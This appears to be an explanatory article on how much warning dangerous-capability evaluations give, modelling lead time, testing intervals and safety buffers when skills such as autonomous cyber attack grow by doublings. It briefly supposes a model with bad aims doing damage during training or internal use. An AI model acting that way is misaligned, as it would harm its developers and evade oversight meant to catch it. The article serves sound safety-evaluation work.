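# How much warning capability evaluations give when dangerous skills grow by doublings

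## What a capability evaluation can warn of

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when testers work to get its best performance. AI companies and some government institutes run these tests to find skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. They also look for weaker forms of these skills, so that developers have time to build safeguards before the danger arrives. The amount of warning depends on how fast the skill grows and how quickly people test for it and respond.

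*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tests of dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which assess whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. A model may be able to write an attack program but never do so unless someone asks. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

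In a test of safeguards, testers try to get past the refusals and filters that a developer has added, whereas in a capability evaluation they prefer to have those protections removed. The UK AI Security Institute disabled the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's models for the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), then gave the models a simulated company network to attack. It cautioned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions.

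### An example from cyber attack

Cyber attack is a convenient example because skill at it comes in stages. Shevlane and colleagues say this skill includes finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading the people and software that guard it.

The simplest stage is the single exploit. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find one weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

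Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

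Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulation so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article cautions that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the model could evade human defenders.

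### Alert, danger and the time between them

Single exploits and half-finished attacks are precursor capabilities, meaning weaker or partial forms of a dangerous skill that tests can detect before the full skill exists. To turn them into a warning, a developer needs two thresholds. The danger threshold, C*, is the capability level at which serious harm becomes possible without stronger safeguards. The developer sets the alert threshold, Ca, below C*, and a test result that reaches Ca triggers action.

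Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sets Ca at finishing The Last Ones at least once and C* at taking over a network like Zero Energy. (The institute set no such thresholds.) The lead time is how long the capability takes to grow from Ca to C*. The institute published its two reports less than eight months apart, but the models had the skills before the reports came out. The detection lag is the delay between a model crossing a threshold and a test showing it.

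*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented the first version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, describes "early warning evaluations" that the company would run often enough to have notice before a model reaches a critical level of capability. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, later found thresholds of some kind in nine of twelve published company policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Shevlane and colleagues recommend looking for warning signs before a large training run starts by testing models from earlier runs and smaller experimental ones, so that the developer can still delay the run, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.

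A developer could instead wait for the dangerous skill itself and hold back any model that has it. This might work against misuse by outsiders, provided the tests are thorough and nobody steals the model. It works much less well if the model itself is the source of the risk, because a test at the end of training could come too late. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a powerful model with bad aims could do damage during training or while only the company's own staff are using it.

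The safety buffer is the ratio between the two thresholds, C*/Ca. For example, if a developer measures attacks by the expert hours they take and sets Ca at 20 hours and C* at 80, the buffer is four. Converting this ratio into months of warning requires a growth rate.

Developers can also measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, a training run that uses the same amount of computing as before counts as twice as large. Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms or improvements after training can produce dangerous skills with no increase in compute, so a developer who doesn't make this adjustment could miss progress. Developers can likewise measure the evaluation interval, the gap between two rounds of testing, in months or in growth in effective compute.

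Most of the lead time may be gone before anyone is safer. What remains is the usable warning:

usable warning = lead time − wait for the next test − time to run and interpret it − time to put safeguards in place

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead time is eight months and evaluations are three months apart. In the worst case, the model crosses Ca just after a round of tests, and three months pass before the next. Running and interpreting the tests takes another two weeks. That figure is not pessimistic, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least one to two weeks for one of METR's own evaluations. If the safeguards then need four months, two weeks of usable warning are left. If they need five months, the usable warning is negative, meaning the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready.

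All of this assumes that the test shows what the model can do, which depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart report that on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the alert threshold had been 50%, the first team would have raised no alarm about a model that was already well past it. Computing budget has a similar effect. The AI Security Institute stopped its runs of The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that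 limit. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the buffer has to cover this error as well as the growth of the skill.

Precursor tests also depend on the precursor appearing before the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart describe the intended case, in which testers find the precursor early enough for safeguards to be ready in time, and two ways the plan can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing. Or both may appear together, for instance because one underlying improvement produces both, in which case testing successive models more often does not help. In the institute's cyber tests, the precursor has so far come first, with success at single exploits well ahead of success at attacking whole networks. This offers some reassurance about hacking but little about other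 dangerous skills.

### Measuring skill by the length of a task

Measuring a skill in doublings requires a scale on which doubling makes sense. A percentage score is a poor choice because it cannot go above 100. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

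The researchers first timed people on tasks ranging from a three-second question (which of four files is a shell script?) to a nine-minute bug fix to programming jobs of eight hours or more. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, attempted most of the 170 tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timings themselves.

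Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. Through these results they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Written out, the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the fit supplies h and β separately for every model. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the general definition: for any success rate q, the horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve passes through q.

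Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve gives the 80% horizon, t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 1 and 0.77. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

Part of the reason is that long tasks offer more chances to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 23 steps, and an 80% chance of finishing one of about seven. The first task is roughly three times as long as the second, which is less than the measured factor of four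 to six. Uneven difficulty among tasks of similar length probably explains some of the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

The success rate that matters depends on the harm. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, well short of 50%. At that rate, an attacker who can retry without penalty, and whose attempts succeed or fail independently, has an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five tries. For that attacker, the 50% horizon understates the danger, and the 80% horizon understates it more. If a single failed attempt would alert the defenders, the relevant success rate is a high one.

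The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. People often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own, but AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times are also closer to those of a new freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project well. The exact horizon values are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, an alert threshold set at 20 hours could actually be at 9 or 46 hours.

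Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety buffer of a given size therefore offers less protection on some parts of the scale than on others.

Every set of tasks also has a test ceiling, the difficulty above which it no longer distinguishes between stronger models. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

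### Three shapes of growth

Under steady doubling, the capability always takes the same time, T, to double. Kwa and colleagues put T at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and later estimates are shorter. Along an S-curve, the capability rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. In a jump, it goes from below Ca to above C* between one model and the next. Early measurements may not reveal which shape a capability is following because, as METR notes, the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential.

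Fast progress can surprise evaluators even when they test closely and repeatedly. The AI Security Institute had tracked cyber skills since 2023 and built Zero Energy itself, yet the speed of progress surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). For each shape of growth, how many months pass between the alert and the danger, and is that enough time to test, decide and put safeguards in place?

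## The mathematics of lead time under steady and accelerating doublings

When a skill doubles steadily, the lead time depends on two numbers: the doubling time and the safety buffer. Start the clock when the capability reaches the alert threshold, Ca. After t months it has doubled t/T times, so its level is

C(t) = Ca × 2^(t/T)

The lead time, L, is the value of t at which this equals the danger threshold, C*. Dividing both sides by Ca gives 2^(L/T) = C*/Ca, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

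L = T × log2(C*/Ca)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, n, between the two thresholds, so L = nT. A safety buffer of 16 contains four doublings, and a buffer of 10 contains about 3.3.

Write V for the evaluation interval, E for the testing time and R for the response time. In the worst case, when the model crosses Ca just after a round of tests, the usable warning is

W = L − V − E − R

If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounds, the average wait is half of V. The worst case is still a better basis for planning, because the developer doesn't know when the crossing will come.

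L is the only term on the right that depends on T. If the skill starts doubling twice as fast, L halves, but running the tests and building the safeguards take as long as before. W therefore shrinks by the same number of months as L.

### A worked example

The thresholds and delays in this example are illustrative. The alert threshold is tasks that take a human expert one hour, and the danger threshold is tasks that take 16 hours, so n is 4. The developer tests every six months and needs one month to test and six months to respond, so the total delay is 13 months.

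Two of the doubling times come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimates for cyber tasks of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend, so the example also includes a hypothetical T of 2 months.

| T (months) | L (months) | W (months) | Time horizon at the next test (month 6) | When results are ready (month 7) | When safeguards are ready (month 13) |
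|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 19 | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 4.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 2 | 8 | −5 | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 91 hours |

Lead time falls by 41% from the first row to the second, but usable warning falls by 69%. In the third row, the developer gets the results in month 7 and the danger arrives in month 8, five months before the safeguards are ready. Even with an average wait of three months for a test, the safeguards would be two months late. They are ready just as the danger arrives when nT equals the 13 months of delay, at a T of 3.25 months.

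### What each remedy buys

Lowering the alert threshold from one hour to 30 minutes doubles the safety buffer and adds one doubling time, T, to the lead time. Testing every three months instead of every six adds three months regardless of T. With slow growth (T = 8 months), the lower threshold adds eight months, more than the six gained by eliminating the wait between tests entirely. With fast growth (T = 2 months), it adds only two months, less than the gain from testing twice as often, and the developer needs both changes just to break even.

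Setting W to zero gives the smallest buffer that covers the delays:

C*/Ca = 2^((V + E + R)/T)

If a skill doubles every T months, the dangerous level must be 2^(13/T) times the warning threshold to cover a 13-month delay. This buffer is about 3 when T is 8, 7 when T is 4.7 and 91 when T is 2. Halving T squares the buffer because T is in the denominator of the exponent, so at a T of one month it would have to be 8,192.

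A buffer of 91 below a danger threshold of 16 hours puts the alert at tasks of about 11 minutes. Alerts that low stop development over models that pose little danger themselves. They may also gain less time than the formula suggests, because part of the buffer lies on the easy stretch of METR's scale that Nguyen and Fithian identified, from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model could go from 11 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, so those nearly one and a half doublings might take much less than 1.5T. Nguyen and Fithian add that the scale could also have flat or steep stretches at longer tasks, beyond the present range.

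The response time is the largest delay the developer directly controls. Building most of the safeguards before the alert, so that only one month of work remains, saves five months at any growth rate. With T at 2 months, that alone raises W from −5 months to zero. However, the developer pays for safeguards it may not need for some time, or ever.

These calculations assume that the danger threshold is set correctly. If serious harm becomes possible at four-hour tasks, the developer has set C* four times too high and has two doublings of lead time instead of four. With T at 4.7 months, L is then 9.4 months and W is −3.6 months, so the developer finishes more than three months late instead of almost six months early, as expected. With T at 8 months, the same mistake removes 16 months of warning, but W is still 3 months.

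Setting C* too high by a factor of k shortens the warning by T × log2(k) months. Weak elicitation also shortens it, by delaying the start of the buffer. If the tests bring out only half of a model's true time horizon, the model can already do two-hour tasks when the measured horizon is one hour, so one doubling of warning is lost. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of its time horizons, estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two, or one doubling time, in each direction, and larger for models near the test ceiling.

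ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human timings of a factor of 2.3, which amounts to 1.2 doublings, or 5.6 months at a doubling time T of 4.7 months. If the developer reads both thresholds off the same set of tasks, the error multiplies both, so their ratio and the lead time stay the same. If C* comes from somewhere else, such as experts' judgement about how long a real attack takes, the lead time is off by the full error.

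### When each doubling is faster than the last

In accelerating growth, each doubling takes a fraction a of the time of the one before. The first takes T, the second aT, the third a²T, and the n doublings between the alert and the danger add up to

L = T(1 − a^n)/(1 − a)

As a approaches 1, this becomes nT again. The table below shows how many months each doubling takes in the one-hour to 16-hour example, starting from a T of 4.7 months.

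| Growth | 1 to 2 hours | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | 8 to 16 hours | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| a = 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| a = 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 11.9 | −1.1 |

The first column is the same in every row. A developer who calculates the lead time from the current doubling time just after the alert gets 18.8 months in all three cases. With a at 0.9, the second doubling comes only half a month early, which is within the error of most estimates of T. Most of the lead time is lost in the last doublings, when the response should already be well under way.

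Setting the alert earlier adds warning but makes the forecast less accurate. If the alert is set eight doublings below the danger instead of four, and the first doubling again takes 4.7 months, the steady formula gives 37.6 months of warning. With a at 0.9, the actual warning is 26.8 months, so the forecast is almost 11 months too long, compared with less than three months for the shorter buffer. The developer's early measurements would still agree with the longer forecast.

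Acceleration also caps the lead time, however high the danger threshold is. The remaining doublings together take less than T/(1 − a), which is 47 months when a is 0.9 and 15.7 months when a is 0.7. When a is 0.7, raising the threshold from 16-hour tasks to 16,000-hour tasks would add less than four months.

The value of 0.9 comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. In its accelerating case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland put the probability of acceleration at 45% and Jurkovic at 40%. Each gave 10% to the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last and L in the example would be 21.8 months. As evidence for acceleration, they cited METR's measurement of faster doublings in 2024–2025 than over the whole period since 2019, though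 it rests on few data points. They also argued that, at least for humans, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. The 10% change in doubling time is a judgement, and they acknowledge that the forecast as a whole relies heavily on intuition.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that steady, accelerating and levelling-off growth all matched them about equally well. The steady curve reached month-long tasks in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic curve, which accelerates, reached them ten months sooner. For tasks of 125 years, the gap was two and a half years. The reliability of these dates is limited by the early-2026 data used to fit the curves, but the gap widens with distance. As with a large buffer, the further off the danger is,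 the more the forecast depends on an acceleration that nobody can yet measure well. METR makes a similar point about a later forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which changing only the assumption about acceleration could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives two reasons to expect doublings to shorten, which would put a below 1. AI may speed up the research that improves AI, and a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards. But a could rise above 1 if developers run into limits on chips, energy, investment or staff.

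There is now some direct evidence for the first of these reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

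If growth in cyber skill sped up by the same proportion from a T of 4.7 months, the example's lead time would fall to 9.4 months and W to −3.6 months. W would be 1.5 months at the low end of the range and −6.7 months at the high end. This conversion is rough because the speed-up is in a general index of capability, and the 4.7-month estimate may already include part of it.

A single speed-up changes *T* once and leaves later doublings steady. For *a* to stay below 1, the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI's help to researchers must increase even to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra still thinks further acceleration is a reasonable default expectation, because better models will speed up the researchers more. A developer choosing a safety buffer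 has to allow for that possibility, because the consequences of being wrong come in the last few months before the danger.

### Errors in the doubling time

Even under steady growth, the doubling time T is an estimate. Since L = nT, an error in T is multiplied by n, the number of doublings in the buffer. The usable warning W changes by the same number of months as L, which is a larger share of W because W is smaller. If T is 4.7 months, a 10% error changes both by 1.9 months, about a third of the 5.8 months of usable warning.

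Estimates of T often rest on only a few models. AISI checked its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and got values from 4.1 to 5.0 months. In the example, those values give between 3.4 and 7 months of usable warning, so changing one model in the sample can change the warning by a factor of two.

The uncertainty in T depends on how many models there are, how far they lie from the trend and how long a period they cover. Researchers usually estimate T by plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and fitting a straight line, whose slope is 1/T doublings per month. Suppose six hypothetical models are released three months apart, each measured with a random error of about half a doubling. The standard error of the slope is 0.5 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. That sum is 157.5, so the standard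 error is about 0.04 doublings per month, against a slope of 0.21. Within one standard error of that slope, T is between 4.0 and 5.8 months and W is between 2.8 and 10.1 months.

Adding older models lengthens the period and makes the estimated slope more stable, but those models may come from a time of slower growth. METR (2026), announcing a revised set of software tasks, reported a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. In the example, the first estimate leaves 4.2 months of usable warning, with a range from 1.1 to 8.2. With the second, the safeguards arrive 1.4 months late. Whether the plan works therefore depends on the starting year, and the right year can't be determined from the mathematics.

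At the other extreme, two models are far too few to estimate the doubling time T. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 that the best time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put the next model, released two and a half months after the previous leader, at about 12 hours. Growth from five to 12 hours in that time implies a T of two months. But the interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which fits any T from about three weeks to two and a half years.

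Errors in the human timings matter less for the doubling time than for the thresholds. A mistake that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down but leaves its slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A mistake that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, but there is no way to test that with the public data.

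Overestimating T is also worse than underestimating it, which is a reason to plan with the short end of the range. A developer who thinks T is 4.7 months will put safeguards in place earlier than necessary if T is really 6, but a month too late if it is really 3.

### Why to set intervals in doublings

A capability grows by a factor of 2^(V/T) between two rounds of tests. Over six months, that factor is 1.7 when T is 8 months, 2.4 when T is 4.7 months and 8 when T is 2 months. Testing every six months is cautious when T is 8 months, but when T is 2 months the capability grows through most of the buffer between rounds. If T fell below 1.5 months, the lead time would be shorter than the interval, and a model could cross both thresholds between two rounds. Barnett and Thiergart attribute this failure to infrequent testing.

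The remedy is to fix the number of doublings between tests. If v is that number, then V = vT, and the usable warning becomes

W = (n − v)T − E − R

With a test at every doubling, v is 1, and the first test after the alert always comes with at least three of the four doublings left. As growth speeds up, the interval between tests shrinks from 8 months to 4.7 to 2 without anyone having to revise the policy. W is 17, 7.1 and −1 months for these three intervals.

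The last figure is negative because testing and response still take seven months. For W to be at least zero, the buffer must satisfy

n ≥ v + (E + R)/T

In the example, testing at every doubling is no longer enough once T falls below 2.3 months. The developer then needs a larger buffer or a faster response.

Accelerating growth strengthens the case against testing at calendar intervals. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (a = 0.7), the skill becomes dangerous in month 11.9. Tests every six months would come in months 6 and 12, so the developer would get only one test before then. Testing at every doubling would give three, in months 4.7, 8.0 and 10.3.

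A developer can't easily tell that a doubling has happened without running the tests. It can estimate this from recent growth, using the short end of the range for T, or it can run a small set of tests often and the full set when the small one shows enough growth. Google DeepMind's framework has a broadly similar provision, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes as allowing more frequent tests, or a different alert threshold, if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. The paper objects that the company doesn't say how large the buffer is or what determines the frequency of testing, and that by the time anyone notices a jump in capability, it may be too large to prepare for. A fixed maximum interval would partly address the second objection, because the developer would test at every estimated doubling or after a set number of months, whichever comes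 first.

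## Why S-curves and jumps shorten the warning

The calculations so far assume that developers can measure ability directly. In practice, testers measure how often a model succeeds at particular tasks. On any one task, the success rate follows an S-curve even when ability doubles on schedule, so testers may notice nothing until much of the lead time has gone. If ability itself follows an S-curve, however, its growth slows, which lengthens the warning. Growth may also stop below the danger threshold, in which case the alert was false.

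### Steady growth measured on one task

In METR's success curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), the odds of success are

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Each doubling of the time horizon h multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length t by 2^β. If β is 1, the odds double every T months, as the horizon does. Going from a 1% success rate (odds of 1 to 99) to 50% then takes log2(99), or about 6.6, doublings. Going from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 50% takes about 3.2.

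Testers who count successes learn nothing until they see one. If attempts are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is (1 − p)^N, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires

N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

That is about 300 attempts at a success rate of 1%, and 29 at 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that serious harm becomes possible when a model succeeds half the time, that β is 1 and that T is 4.7 months. Each row of the table is one doubling later than the row above.

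| Success rate | Months until 50% | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 300 |
| 2% | 26 | 150 |
| 4% | 22 | 76 |
| 7% | 17 | 39 |
| 14% | 12 | 20 |
| 24% | 8 | 11 |
| 39% | 3 | 6 |

Although ability grows at a constant rate, the success rate rises by less than seven percentage points over the first three doublings and by 32 points over the next three.

Doubling the number of attempts lets an evaluation detect a skill at roughly half the odds of success, which adds T/β months of warning. Going from 29 attempts to 300 adds 3.5 doublings, or 16 months when T is 4.7 but only 7 months when T is 2. METR launches six runs per task, which gives a 95% chance of at least one success only once the model's success rate on that task reaches about 39%. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%,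 which is seven months from 50%.

If an attacker can retry cheaply, the danger starts at success rates well below 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50. At that price, 300 attempts would cost $15,000 and give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success with a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Testers who made 29 attempts with the same model would probably have seen no successes. To get any warning of this attacker, testers have to make more attempts than the attacker can afford, or test something easier than the full attack.

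Repeated attempts at the same task also give testers less information than the formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on eight-hour tasks because it always solves one in ten and never solves the others. Then 29 attempts at one task have a 10% chance of producing a success, while one attempt at each of 29 different tasks has a 95% chance. Testers who want early warning should therefore add more tasks before adding more runs of each task.

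Once evaluators have seen some successes, they can plot the results on a scale that shows early gains more clearly. Nguyen and Fithian plot success at fixed task lengths in log-odds against the models' release dates. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

### Steeper curves leave less time

Each of these times is inversely proportional to the slope β. From 1% to 50% takes 8.6T when β is 0.77 and 3.3T when β is 2, so a shallower curve gives a longer warning. But the estimated slope depends on results that have little to do with dangerous tasks. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, explains that AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. In the same note, replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and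 nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The implied β rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9, and the time from 1% to 50% falls from about 11T to about 7T.

The low end of the curve, which matters most for early warning, is the least well measured. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided little data on tasks that the strongest models nearly always fail. An estimated success rate of 1% is therefore extrapolated from the middle of the curve.

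A different curve fits much of the same data and gives far less warning. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Doubling the time horizon does the reverse and takes the square root. Successive doublings take a model from 1% to 10%, 32% and 56%, and it reaches 50% after 2.7 doublings instead of 6.6. Ten times as many attempts, 300 instead of 29, now buy a single doubling. At a T of 4.7 months, that is 4.7 months of extra warning, where the logistic curve promised 16.

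Ord judged that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve. After later analyses found success falling off more slowly on long tasks, Ord concluded in February 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, each can have its own constant failure rate, and averaging over them produces exactly METR's logistic curve, for any β up to 1. The average curve can therefore be shallow even when the curve for every task is steep, and a developer worried about one particular attack needs the curve for that task.

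Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence of how steep the S-curve is. Zhao used them to estimate an exponent that equals 1 if the chance of failure per minute stays constant and exceeds 1 if that chance rises during the task. For the strongest models, the median estimate was about 1.9 on METR's newer set of tasks and 2.6 on the older set. If better models only stretch the time scale in Zhao's formula, then with an exponent of 2 the climb from 1% to 50% success takes only 1.4 doublings, or 6.4 months. The estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, chiefly that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. On the newer tasks with human timings, the intervals for all the strongest models included an exponent of 1, so their failure rates may be constant.

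METR's results include very steep rises on single tasks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, success on one public task went from 0% to 83% and on another from 0% to 100%, while the overall time horizon little more than doubled. METR takes this as a sign of how noisy results from a small number of tasks are. A developer tracking only a handful of dangerous tasks has to contend with the same noise.

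### When ability itself levels off

Now suppose that ability has a ceiling, K. Starting from the alert threshold, it grows as

C(t) = K/(1 + (K/Ca − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

where t is again in months and T is the doubling time far below the ceiling. Setting C(t) equal to C* gives the lead time:

L = T × [log2(C*/Ca) + log2((K − Ca)/(K − C*))]

The first logarithm is the same as under steady growth. The second is always positive, so a ceiling always lengthens the warning. In the earlier example, with the alert at one-hour tasks, the danger at 16-hour tasks and T at 4.7 months, the lead time under steady growth was 18.8 months. It rises to 19.9 months with a ceiling of 100 hours and to 29.4 months with a ceiling of 20 hours. If the ceiling is 16 hours or less, the skill never reaches the danger level.

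A developer can't tell these cases apart at the time of the alert, because the growth rates differ by less than the usual error in T. The rate is still 99% of its early value if the ceiling is 100 hours, and 93% if the ceiling is 15 hours.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the ceiling may be near. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, METR had minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon, so the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

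Later data count against this fit. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if it was near the curve, the ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. The following February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the wide interval was 5.3 hours.

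Ge and colleagues also offer a more flexible model, in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training into models in 2024. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing only after the last one has. They estimate that the basic model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026, after which progress would need a new breakthrough. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing faster than before, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau that year. Growth could still come from a series of S-curves, however. If it does, a pause after the alert may be the gap between two of them, and a developer who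 relaxed during the pause would lose part of the lead time.

Fitting the curve earlier doesn't solve this. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that early data may contain no information about the ceiling or the turning point, so fitting an S-curve to them gives "spurious certainty". Its example is a new technology whose first buyers behave differently from later ones. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data worsen this bias. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which is also the cautious choice for a developer deciding whether an alert is false.

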